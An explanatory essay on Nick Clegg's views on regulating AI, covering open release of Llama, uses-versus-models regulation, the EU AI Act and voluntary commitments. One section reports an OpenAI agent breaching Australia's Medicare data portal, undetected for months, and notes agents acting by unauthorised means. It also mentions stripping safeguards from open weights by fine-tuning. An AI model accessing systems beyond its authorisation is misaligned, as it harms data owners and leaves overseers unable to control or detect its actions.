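# Nick Clegg's Views on Regulating AI

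## Clegg's career and his view of AI's dangers

Sir Nick Clegg is a British former politician who ran policy at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, when governments began to write rules for artificial intelligence. There he argued for light-touch regulation, with few binding rules on AI and a reliance mainly on existing law, technical standards and company promises. He left in January 2025 and now invests in technology companies. By September 2026 he was telling audiences that AI laboratories could not go on regulating themselves, though he still dismissed talk of extinction.

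Clegg began his career in Brussels, working from 1994 to 1999 as an official of the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. He then sat for five years in the European Parliament, which amends those laws and votes on them. He entered the UK Parliament in 2005, became leader of the Liberal Democrats in 2007 and served as deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, in what Thought Economics calls the country's first coalition government since the war. In 2014, while he was in office, Google bought DeepMind, then Britain's leading AI company. He did not object, and when Dunn (2026) pressed him on whether he regretted it, in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, he said no.

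Facebook, now Meta, hired him in 2018, and he rose to president of global affairs. The post gave him a large stake in AI policy. In Chatham House's *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, a public interview from 2024, he put Meta's spending on AI data centres that year at around $40 billion. Meta also released its Llama models openly, publishing their weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) so that others could run and alter them. He said Meta could do this because selling access to models was not crucial to its business, which relies on advertising. Meta would therefore have been directly subject to a law with duties for whoever builds or releases a model, while a law about how people use models would have applied mostly to others. He also complained that the EU was stopping Meta from training on public European material.

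His business interests have since shifted. HumanX's *Europe, Sovereignty, and the AI Race*, a conference listing, dates his move to the venture capital firm Hiro Capital to December 2025. Hiro backs European companies in spatial computing, which blends digital objects with physical surroundings, so its returns depend on whether young European firms can afford to comply with regulation. He has also become a director of Nscale, a data-centre company that stands to gain if Britain and Europe decide to buy less computing power from America. Clegg told Dunn that they should depend less on American technology. He also sits on the advisory board of Efekta, which sells an AI teaching platform to governments and has more than 4.5 million students in countries such as Brazil and Rwanda. The EU's AI Act classes some educational uses of AI as high-risk, including grading students. Obligations on how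 AI is used could therefore cost Efekta money, whereas the main threat to his interests at Meta came from obligations on the models themselves.

### Promises, standards and laws

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its conduct, such as those Meta and other firms made to the White House in July 2023. No regulator enforces these promises as such. A technical standard is a shared specification, such as a common format for watermarks, the often invisible signals that mark images, video or text as AI-generated. Engineers can check whether a product meets the standard, but no company has to adopt it unless a law or a customer requires it. A binding law creates duties, and a regulator or court can punish a company that ignores them. Lawmakers must also decide whether to regulate uses of AI or the models themselves. Regulating uses means placing legal duties on what people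 do with an AI system and the harm it causes. For example, a bank that unfairly rejects borrowers would be responsible whichever model it used. Regulating models means placing duties on how developers build, test or release them, regardless of their later use. For example, a developer might have to check before release whether a model helps people make pathogens.

Clegg has mostly favoured rules on how AI is used, a preference that depends on his judgement of what AI models can do. A model that is just a clumsy predictor of text can do little harm until someone uses it, but one that can act on its own may cause harm while it is still being developed.

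### "Quite stupid"

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use. That March, some 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, had asked for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, and in May hundreds of experts had signed a short warning about its dangers. Clegg went on the BBC's *Today* programme the morning after the release to calm these fears.

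*Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...* (Taylor, 2023) quotes Clegg most fully. He said the warnings of existential threat concerned models that "don't currently exist", systems with autonomy and agency that could think for themselves and reproduce. Meta's models fell far short of that, he said, and were in many ways "quite stupid". He described them as vast textual databases with "no innate autonomous intelligence at all" that work like "great gigantic auto-fill tools", guessing the next word in response to a prompt.

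Part of this is right, since a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. But training leaves the model with weights, not a database of documents to look things up in. The bigger problem is concluding from how a model works that it can do little. Predicting the next word puts no obvious limit on how good the predictions can become. To reliably predict the next line of correct proofs that nobody has written yet, for example, a model would have to get the mathematics right somehow.

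Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton and co-chair of the UK government's AI review, objected to the release itself, which she said was "a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". She worried about how anyone would regulate the models after an open release, and asked whether the public could trust the industry to regulate itself or whether the industry would work with governments. The BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline gives the fullest account of her argument.

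Clegg called this hyperbole. He said Llama 2 could not even generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon". Other developers were regularly releasing models openly, he said, so the only question was how to do it responsibly. He "strongly agreed" that AI needed regulation. According to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*, he added that Meta had 350 people stress-test its models over several months. He asserted, "without any fear of contradiction", that Meta's models were safer than any others on open release.

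Clegg had the stronger argument about Hall's bomb comparison. Llama 2 was a weak model by later standards, and nobody has shown it to be anything like a template for a weapon. But Hall's main question was who checks these models, and Clegg answered that Meta had checked Llama 2. A company also cannot recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. Meta had reason to know this, since the first Llama had leaked online within a week of its launch.

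### Bletchley Park

Clegg represented Meta at the international AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments including those of the US, France and China also attended. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that just before the summit he compared the fear of AI to earlier moral panics over video games, radio, the bicycle and the internet. He said critics were holding a "Dutch auction", each trying to outdo the last with a more outlandish scenario. He added that people had predicted ten years earlier that automation would leave no truck drivers by 2023, but America was short of them.

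The truck example is a fair criticism of one forecast, but it is a weak general argument because it picks a prediction that failed and leaves out the ones that came true early. Hogg's report also includes a related claim from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, that large companies might prefer not to compete with open models and so might have a motive for spreading alarm. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. His case undermines the theory that the fear is a sales technique, though it does not settle whether the threat is real.

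Clegg did warn of one risk that week, telling governments to prepare for AI to be used to interfere with the 2024 elections (LBC, *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*, 2023). A year later, at Chatham House, he said AI had so far had strikingly little effect on elections "at a systemic level", but that this could change overnight. He was more careful about this risk than about extinction, since he checked his warning against what had happened and left the question open.

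Clegg made his most specific statement about what AI models lacked on a panel in Davos in January 2024. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that they do not understand the world, that "they can't reason, they can't plan", and that they do not know the meaning of the words they produce. He called them highly sophisticated autocomplete. He granted that the world would be "in a different paradigm" if systems developed autonomy, but said "we're nowhere near that yet". Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, thought the argument over intelligence was a distraction. He wanted to ask what a system could observably do, such as whether it could schedule, plan, organise, buy or book.

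By the time of the Chatham House interview, Clegg was directing his complaint at the summit. He recalled asking Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, whether two days of coverage of AI's dangers had made "Mrs Miggins" round the corner keener on the technology or more frightened of it. He thought it had made her more frightened, and for no good reason, because the technology was "way more stupid and rudimentary than people think it is". He described it as a guessing machine that gives silly answers.

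Clegg cited no polling to support his claim about Mrs Miggins. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an Oxford reflection on the summit, disagreed with him, arguing that the event had done good overall, had started a badly needed conversation, and was much better than no debate at all.

Clegg's argument in the Chatham House interview was also lopsided, because he counted future models when describing AI's benefits but ruled them out when discussing its harms. He credited AI with new antibiotics, said it could transform how citizens deal with the state, and predicted that people would soon plan and book their holidays by talking to it. Most of these claims were about systems that did not yet exist in 2024.

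### What has changed by late 2026

The strongest models now meet every criterion on Suleyman's list. They reason through long problems and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They plan and finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Companies sell them as agents that browse, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts, taking many steps without a person approving each one.

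Clegg's remarks that AI models "can't reason, can't plan" and are "quite stupid" were rough but defensible descriptions of Llama 2, but they are now out of date. His remark about guessing the next word still more or less describes how a language model writes, but it is no longer much of a guide to what the model can do. His claim that AI was "nowhere near" autonomy also looks dated after less than three years. Today's agents mostly pursue tasks that people set them, sometimes by means nobody authorised, and they still make things up. They are not the self-willed, self-copying machines he described in his BBC interview, but they do take actions, which he treated as a distant prospect in 2024.

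In 2023, Clegg set the warnings aside because they concerned models nobody had built. That reason no longer holds, because some of the abilities in question now exist, and anyone who wants to dismiss the rest needs a different argument. None of this proves that AI will kill anyone.

Clegg also argues that frightened people make bad law. At Davos he said that predictions about artificial general intelligence, a term for human-level AI that data scientists could not agree how to define, had distorted the previous year's debate. People had argued against open release because of "some distant future which we can't even guess", while the job he thought most urgent, creating a common way to detect AI-made images and video, had still not been done. On this account, alarm draws ministers towards remote catastrophes and away from nearer problems, and gives them a reason to leave the technology with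 a handful of rich companies. This argument does not depend on his claim about AI's capability, since someone could think AI extremely powerful and still expect a panicking parliament to regulate it badly, perhaps with worse consequences.

The Bletchley Park summit, Clegg's favourite example, is weak evidence for his argument because it ended in a declaration and no binding law. Clegg also supplied a counterexample. He said at Davos that governments had taken some fifteen years to decide on rules for social media, swinging from euphoria to pessimism on the way, and that it was "a lot healthier" to debate AI while the technology was still developing. Complacency, then, makes bad law as well. His political claim can stand without his claim about AI's capability, but it loses some of its force, because waiting for calm does little harm while AI systems are limited and more as they improve.

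### Still hyperbole

Clegg has remained skeptical of superintelligence since leaving Meta. In Newsio's *Chance of AI market correction is ‘pretty high’* (October 2025), he pushed back on the concept and complained of "unbelievable, crazy valuations" in the industry. In the April 2026 interview with Dunn, he was "delighted" at the prospect of AI teaching millions of children. When Dunn asked about governments that might use such a teacher to spread their ideology, Clegg replied that politicians have always wanted their worldview in the classroom, and said, "I don't think it's the technology that changes that dynamic". He had not discussed with his Efekta colleagues what they would do if China asked them to comply with its policy of patriotic education.

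Dunn thinks Clegg is a poor judge of long-term consequences, and gives a good example. In 2010 Clegg opposed new nuclear power stations because they would deliver nothing until 2022. In 2026 he said Britain had missed its chance to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products are built on, partly because British energy costs too much. This is only one example, and it concerns electricity, but it resembles his reasoning in the BBC interview, where he gave little weight to a danger that had not yet arrived.

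In September 2026, after an Anthropic whistleblower warned that AI could "kill us all" by 2030, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown in AI development (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the worries were made up, and Clegg sided with him. On 29 October, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg* (Lester, 2026) reported his view that the idea of AI evolving into a Terminator-style robot that would "zap us all" was "just nonsense".

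Clegg also used the word "hyperbole" about Wendy Hall in 2023, when the model under discussion was Llama 2. The Terminator is also the easiest version of the worry to rebut, and a call to slow development does not depend on it. Yet five weeks earlier, in Amsterdam, he had said that AI companies needed minimum standards for transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody. In *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, Constantin (2026) reports that his reason was public hostility to AI, not the risk of extinction. He saw an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, most visible in cancelled American data-centre projects, and expected it to get worse without such standards.

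## Regulating risks and uses instead of the technology

When an Indian interviewer asked Clegg in August 2023 who should regulate AI, he described how to decide what laws were needed but named no regulator. In Business Today's *India, Europe and US are the tripod for future governance*, he said the job was to work out "what harms and problems you're trying to deal with", such as copyright and misinformation, and then ask whether existing laws were enough. He suspected that some could be applied to AI and that "some new laws will be required" for the remaining problems. He hoped governments would develop the new laws "as internationally as possible", since the technology was bigger than any country or company.

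An employer whose AI screening tool rejects older applicants, for instance, is probably already breaking age discrimination law, so parliament only has to make sure someone enforces it. But a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate may have broken no law, if the statute covers only real photographs. In that case, under this approach, parliament would need to pass a new law.

The interviewer pointed out that countries were moving at different speeds. Clegg answered that rushing to regulate something nobody had properly analysed was as dangerous as being too slow, because hasty laws could stifle innovation. He does not oppose all AI law, though. He repeated that new laws would be necessary, and asked only for "a little bit of time to get it right". But his approach sets no deadline. Taking a little time does little damage when the harm is small and a court can put it right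 afterwards, but Clegg did not say what to do when the harm is large and a court cannot put it right.

International agreement could take the longest. In *The Future of Speech Online*, Clegg (2024) called democratic governments' recent internet rules necessary and inevitable, but worried that the internet was splitting into national and regional silos. At Chatham House the same year, he said he expected that trend to accelerate, though he wished otherwise. A government that followed both pieces of advice would be waiting for international agreement that Clegg thought unlikely.

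### Risks, uses and applications

Clegg summed up his position on a World Economic Forum panel in Davos in January 2024, saying "it's always better to try and regulate the risks not the technology itself". He was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, who had praised the EU's approach of sorting AI risks sector by sector as a sensible first step and suggested that Clegg would agree.

People often paraphrase Meta's position as "regulate the uses" or "regulate the applications", which is different from regulating risks. A risk is the chance of some harm, whatever its cause. A use is what somebody does with a system, such as forging a politician's voice. An application is a product that runs on a model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. A law that makes developers test whether their model could help someone produce anthrax would regulate a risk, but it would apply to the model itself.

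Clegg's words in Delhi and Davos support the terms "harms" and "risks", while Suleyman spoke of applications. The paraphrase is defensible, since misinformation is mostly a matter of how people use AI. But the copyright problem, the other harm Clegg named in Delhi, arises partly during training, before anyone uses the model.

Clegg never set out the case for regulating uses step by step. A fair reconstruction has three premises:

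1. AI does harm when somebody uses it.
2. The same model serves good uses and bad ones.
3. A duty on the model burdens everyone who uses it, while a duty on misuse burdens only the people who misuse it.

Matt Brittin, who ran Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, used an everyday example to make the same argument that June at a conference of the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association (IAPP, 2024). An Italian data regulator had told him that a fork can be used to eat spaghetti or to stab someone in the hand. "We don't ban forks," Brittin said, "but we have consequences for their misuse."

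The second premise is plainly true. Suleyman noted at Davos that much of the software behind Ukraine's resistance, including its targeting and image recognition, was open source, and an invader could run the same code. The third is also true, but it leaves out the size of the burden, which is zero for almost all users when a model refuses to explain how to make anthrax.

Suleyman challenged the first premise. Clegg had conceded a few minutes earlier that autonomous systems would change matters, and Suleyman asked him, "You might need to regulate autonomy; you just said that, right?" Suleyman argued that the law would have to cover capabilities as well as applications, because a system that acts alone is much more dangerous than one with a human in the loop, and a general system is more dangerous than a narrow one.

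He did not explain why, but the reasons can be inferred. Legislators can write rules for each use of a narrow system, such as reading X-rays, but they cannot foresee everything people will do with a general one. A law based on a list of uses will therefore always have gaps. When a system acts autonomously, no person makes the decision that the law would otherwise judge. A fork is neither general nor autonomous. Clegg did not answer because the moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin, turned to the politicians on the panel.

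### An election deepfake

Sorkin asked who is responsible when somebody uses AI to sway an election, the user or the company that built it. Leo Varadkar, then Ireland's prime minister, said it was mainly the person misusing the technology.

Suppose a fake recording of a candidate spreads two days before a vote. Whoever made it is the obvious defendant, and a platform might also be liable if it ignored a legal duty to remove the recording. The company that made the voice software is only indirectly connected to the harm. A rule on uses fits this case well, and so does the approach Clegg described at Chatham House. He said Meta designed its misinformation policies to be "technologically agnostic", so they applied whether a person or a machine had made the false item.

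That only helps if the item breaks a rule. Clegg also said that legislators had left much objectionable content legal, and that when they shouted at him about it, he sometimes told them to pass a law and Meta would follow it. So by his own method, there was a gap for legislation to fill.

Timing is the harder problem, because police may need weeks to find the forger, who may live abroad, and courts very rarely rerun elections. Any protection voters get in those two days comes from the platform. In LBC's *AI can be ‘sword and shield’ against misinformation, Sir Nick Clegg says* (2024), Clegg said it was right to be vigilant about election disinformation, but that AI was a defence as well as a threat. His usual evidence was that AI had cut hate speech on Facebook by more than half, to about two posts in every 10,000.

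That is a real achievement, but it concerns hate speech. Clegg said at Chatham House that Meta's automated filters work best on patterns that repeat. His example was Islamic State propaganda, 99.8% of which he thought Meta removed before anyone reported it. A new forgery of a candidate's voice is much less like anything the filters have processed before. Meta had also told its fact-checkers not to check politicians' own posts, so a forgery shared by a rival candidate might escape fact-checking too.

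### An open model that helps make a weapon

Making a biological weapon is already a grave crime almost everywhere, whatever tools the culprit used, so a legislator following Clegg's method might find no gap in existing law. Under a law that dealt only with uses, the AI developer would not be liable unless a victim successfully sued for negligence.

But prosecution would come after the attack, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Suleyman raised this case at Davos. He granted that it is hard to stop people doing bad things with a phone or a laptop, and he thought AI was not so different in general, but he made an exception for weapons. Developers of both open and closed models could hold back the dangerous capability "at source", he said, "rather than relying on some bad actor not to do bad things".

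Clegg defended open release by arguing that it makes models safer over time. He told Chatham House that encryption and the rest of the cybersecurity industry run on open code because anyone can look for flaws in it, and that Meta had let hackers in Las Vegas attack Llama. The analogy works when the people running the software want it fixed, as a bank does, but somebody who wants a weapon will keep using the old version.

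Clegg's other answer, which he gave Wendy Hall in 2023, was that other developers were releasing models openly anyway. If so, one company's restraint achieves little, which is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer. Such a rule has to apply before release to be of much use, so it means regulating models, at least for this risk.

### An agent that breaks in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

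Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authority, but only for a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person, and if nobody told this one to break in, prosecutors might not find an OpenAI employee with the required intent. The company might still be liable for negligence or under privacy law, though a court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a system that chooses its own steps. Australian authorities could do nothing for about three months because they did not know about the break-in.

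This case most weakens the argument for regulating uses. When a company runs its own agent, it is both developer and user, so the distinction between regulating models and regulating uses doesn't help a legislator. The obvious remedies are to require the companies that build and run agents to contain them, monitor them and report breaches quickly.

Clegg's Delhi method works better than the slogan for a break-in with no guilty person. A legislator who followed it would name the harm, see that existing law handles it badly, and write a new law, though one that Meta would have disliked in 2023.

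People who are harmed also have to be able to claim compensation, and governments have been slow to act on that too. In Britain, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on regulating AI in autumn 2026 that treated the right to an effective remedy as one of three key principles, along with privacy and non-discrimination. The government was due to reply by 14 November. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that it had not done so.

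### "A different paradigm"

At Davos, Clegg in effect made an exception to his rule for systems with "an autonomy and agency of their own", but he did not say what rule should apply to them instead.

The previous July he had backed an international agency to guide the regulation of AI and warned governments against fragmented laws, according to Digital Watch's *Meta’s global policy chief warns governments against ‘fragmented’ laws around AI*. That summary doesn't mention any condition about autonomy for the agency or specify what powers he wanted it to have. Varadkar was a little more definite at Davos, where he wanted a treaty and an agency, cautiously compared them to the international regime for atomic energy, and admitted that treaties are hard to get. Atomic inspectors examine reactors and fuel without waiting to see what a country does with them. An AI agency like that would examine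 models and data centres, which fits Clegg's exception much better than his general rule.

The agents of 2026 mostly do not meet his condition if "of their own" means having goals that no human gave them. But the Medicare agent did meet it if the phrase means choosing and carrying out harmful steps that no human picked.

The looser reading suits this purpose better. A law on uses works by deterring people who might choose to misuse a system. When the system itself makes the harmful choice, the law has nobody to deter, whether or not the machine wants anything. On that reading, the exception now applies to a fair number of commercial products, and Clegg's own reasoning should lead him to support rules on what AI systems can do.

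In September 2026, Clegg called for standards that apply to every company, basing his case on public hostility to AI. Constantin reports that he said this did not necessarily mean testing models before release. A month later, he made fun of the Terminator.

Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, now shares Clegg's view that AI needs international rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he said in December 2026 that domestic legislation could not put the brakes on the most advanced AI, and that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. His own government seems less sure. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October it tabled a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Britain is therefore seeking power over developers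 without waiting for an international agency.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, was originally close to what people now call Meta's position. It ranks uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens on their behaviour and penalises them for low scores. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly have to carry a disclosure, and spam filters and most video games face almost no new rules.

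ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the Act. A model that can write a sonnet, mark an essay or screen a job applicant does not fit into a ranking of uses, so lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. Their developers must document how the model works, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that the largest models, which took more than 10^25 calculations to train, pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. Openly released models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are in that top group.

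Clegg was unimpressed by the celebrations when the Act passed. He told the IAPP conference in June 2024 that regulators tended to treat passing a law as a success in itself. He judged a law by its contents, by whether officials apply it based on how the technology really works instead of misperceptions of it, and by whether it can apply evenly across the world.

These are sensible things to ask, but no European law could satisfy the last one on its own. The demand for realism can also backfire. In the same session, Clegg described current AI as prediction systems that "don't know anything about the world". A law closely fitted to that description in 2024 would have barely covered an AI agent breaking into a health portal two years later.

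By September 2026 he was calling the Act "a dog's dinner". According to Constantin's report, he complained that lawmakers had responded to the sudden rise of generative AI by adding new parts to an outdated bill instead of stopping to ask whether they needed a different law. He compared this to "building a plane while it's flying" and said he had warned members of the European Parliament at the time.

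Clegg is right about the chronology, and a law with two designs is harder to follow than a law with one. But the ranking of uses was the part that stopped working when ChatGPT arrived. Lawmakers saw a harm that their text did not cover and legislated for it, which is more or less what Clegg had recommended in Delhi. Starting again would also have meant repeating a process that took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the models kept improving.

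Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, defended it at the IAPP conference. He said it had come at the right time, as AI was entering mainstream use, and that its rules gave industry a sense of direction without hampering innovation. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he conceded that regulators and companies still had to prove the approach worked.

Most of the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses have not yet taken effect. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postpones these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), a critic who thinks the Act overregulates called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had merely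 bought itself time. The duties on general-purpose models, the late additions that Clegg objects to, have applied since August 2025.

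## Voluntary commitments and common standards

On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2, President Biden announced that seven American companies had made eight promises about AI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Clegg went to the White House that day for Meta. The promises fill a few pages of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and five of the eight apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market:

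| Promise | Only for models beyond the 2023 frontier? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Test models for dangers such as help with weapons, partly with outside experts | Yes |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | No |
| 3. Guard proprietary and unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Yes |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio, images and video | Yes |
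| 6. Publish reports on what models can and can't do, with safety results | Yes |
| 7. Research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | No |
| 8. Apply advanced AI to problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

Nobody was responsible for enforcing the commitments. The companies accepted no deadlines or penalties, and the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) that the promises of outside oversight did not specify who would do the auditing. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue an American company that deceives consumers, but it is hard to prove that a company deceived anyone by failing to "advance privacy". James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that many tech companies had not honoured earlier voluntary pledges.

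Clegg praised the AI commitments that Meta and other tech firms made to the White House. In his statement for Meta, which FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* quotes in full, he called them "an important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails are established" and said they created "a model for other governments to follow".

Those two descriptions are in tension, because a first step implies that something firmer will follow, while a government that copied the model would end up with more voluntary promises. The White House was clearer, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Meta therefore signed up to commitments that were expected to be replaced by law, though Clegg's statement mentioned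 only "guardrails", which could mean either voluntary promises or binding rules.

The best defence of the promises is that they were quick. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding legislation would take time to pass, and that the promises provided some accountability in the meantime.

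### What the promises meant for Llama 2

The voluntary commitments that Clegg welcomed on 21 July meant very little for Llama 2. Five of the eight applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier, which the White House said included GPT-4. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so none of the five covered it. The other three concerned the company's general conduct and put no conditions on any release. Meta had stress-tested Llama 2 anyway, but the commitments would not have required it to.

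The scope was also ambiguous. It depended on "the current industry frontier", and the White House did not explain whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each new release. If it meant the day of each release, none of the five commitments would ever apply to a company that always released the second-best model.

The security promise had a different gap. It covered "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so it did not apply to Llama 2, whose weights anyone could already download. If Meta had then trained a model well beyond GPT-4, it would have had to test the model and protect its weights from theft before release. It could then have published the weights for everybody, because no test result obliged a company to hold a model back.

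Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noticed this within days. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre quoted a White House line about releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered" and called it "a gaping hole". His example was Llama 2. An uncensored version of one of its variants had appeared online a day after the release. His colleague Tim Fist explained that anyone who holds the weights can easily restore behaviour the developer had suppressed by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further.

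Fist also observed that companies had a financial reason to protect their weights, since a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to train. The third promise therefore mostly committed companies to what was already in their interest, and it did not affect the one company on the list whose strategy was to release its weights.

As written, the guardrails Clegg praised hardly applied to Llama 2, which he had defended on the radio two days earlier. That did not make Llama 2 dangerous, and it was reasonable to start with the strongest models. Fist thought the deal was meaningful because the seven companies included most of the companies able to build them.

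### Why a watermark needs everybody

At Davos in January 2024, Clegg proposed common standards for invisible watermarks on AI-generated pictures, calling this "the most urgent task facing us today". "You can't regulate something if you can't first detect it," he said, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He complained that each company was taking its own approach.

An image generator can shift the colours of many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. It can also attach a signed record of the image's origin to the file, as in Content Credentials, a format from an industry coalition called C2PA. A platform such as Instagram can then check each upload and add a label. If every generator uses its own method, Instagram needs a separate detector for each one and the cooperation of its maker, whereas a common standard can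 let one check cover them all.

Common standards for marking AI-generated images only work if small companies adopt them too, as Clegg stressed. If nineteen of the twenty popular image generators mark their pictures, somebody who wants to fake a photograph of a candidate taking a bribe will use the twentieth. The marks still help with the many people who post AI images without meaning to deceive anyone. But users who are used to seeing labels may take the unlabelled forgery for a real photograph, so partial coverage could make the worst fakes more convincing.

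Clegg was right about this, which is a problem for anyone relying on voluntary promises, because the generators most likely to stay out are those whose customers don't want a mark. Perhaps that is why he said that, if he were still in politics, he would "force the pace" on getting the whole industry to agree. *AI watermarking 'most urgent task' for regulators, Meta's Clegg warns* (Krupa and Hersey, 2024) reported this as a call for global regulation. His words were a bit weaker, because although he described a job for governments, he asked for standards and left open whether a law should require them.

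Open release makes the standard harder to achieve. People who run an open image generator on their own computers can often delete the code that adds the mark. Training the mark into the weights is more robust, but someone with the weights can try to train it out. Clegg argued for both open release and universal watermarking in the same answer at Davos and did not discuss the conflict. Closed models have a milder version of the problem. Caleb Withers, also at the Center for a New American Security, warned in 2023 that people can generally defeat watermarks by editing the content. He also thought the White House had missed a chance by leaving out text, the main output of the most powerful systems at the time.

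On 6 February 2024, soon after Davos, Clegg told Good Morning America that Facebook, Instagram and Threads would start labelling images made with tools from OpenAI, Midjourney and other companies, as well as Meta's own, in the coming months. He hoped it would be "a big step forward" but admitted it would not be a "perfect solution".

Ten days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Meta and nineteen other companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024). More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year. The accord targets convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about when, where and how to vote, according to Bruegel's *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start*. At the launch, Clegg said the work was "bigger than any one company" (Munich Security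 Conference, *The launch of the AI Elections Accord*, 2024).

The companies promised only "reasonable precautions", and the Associated Press called the accord "largely symbolic" in KSL's *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery*. Some of the smaller companies Clegg had wanted did sign, including ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software. Midjourney, one of the most popular image generators, did not sign and, because the accord was voluntary, could not be made to.

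### Did the companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first thorough attempt to check whether the companies had kept their promises. Eight more companies had signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The researchers broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The team settled the rest by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to the promises' vague wording.

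The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, so Meta would be assessed even if its model was less powerful than OpenAI's. They did this partly because the White House had changed the scope of the commitments for the September round to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Meta satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators, or 67%, which tied it with Amazon and put it behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

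Meta's scores ranged from full marks for watermarking to none for protecting model weights. It earned points for internal and external testing but not for testing against every danger on the White House's list. It also got no point for sharing non-public information with the government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they did. Meta had claimed to meet the information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publication.

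Some of these numbers are less reliable than they appear. The average for watermarking was 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. For weight security, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending entirely on whether Palantir scores zero or full marks. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

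A bigger limitation is that a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Meta may therefore have protected its weights well despite scoring zero on that measure. The score also partly reflects Meta's strategy, because the company planned to publish the weights of its main models anyway, though it still had to guard the next model until release.

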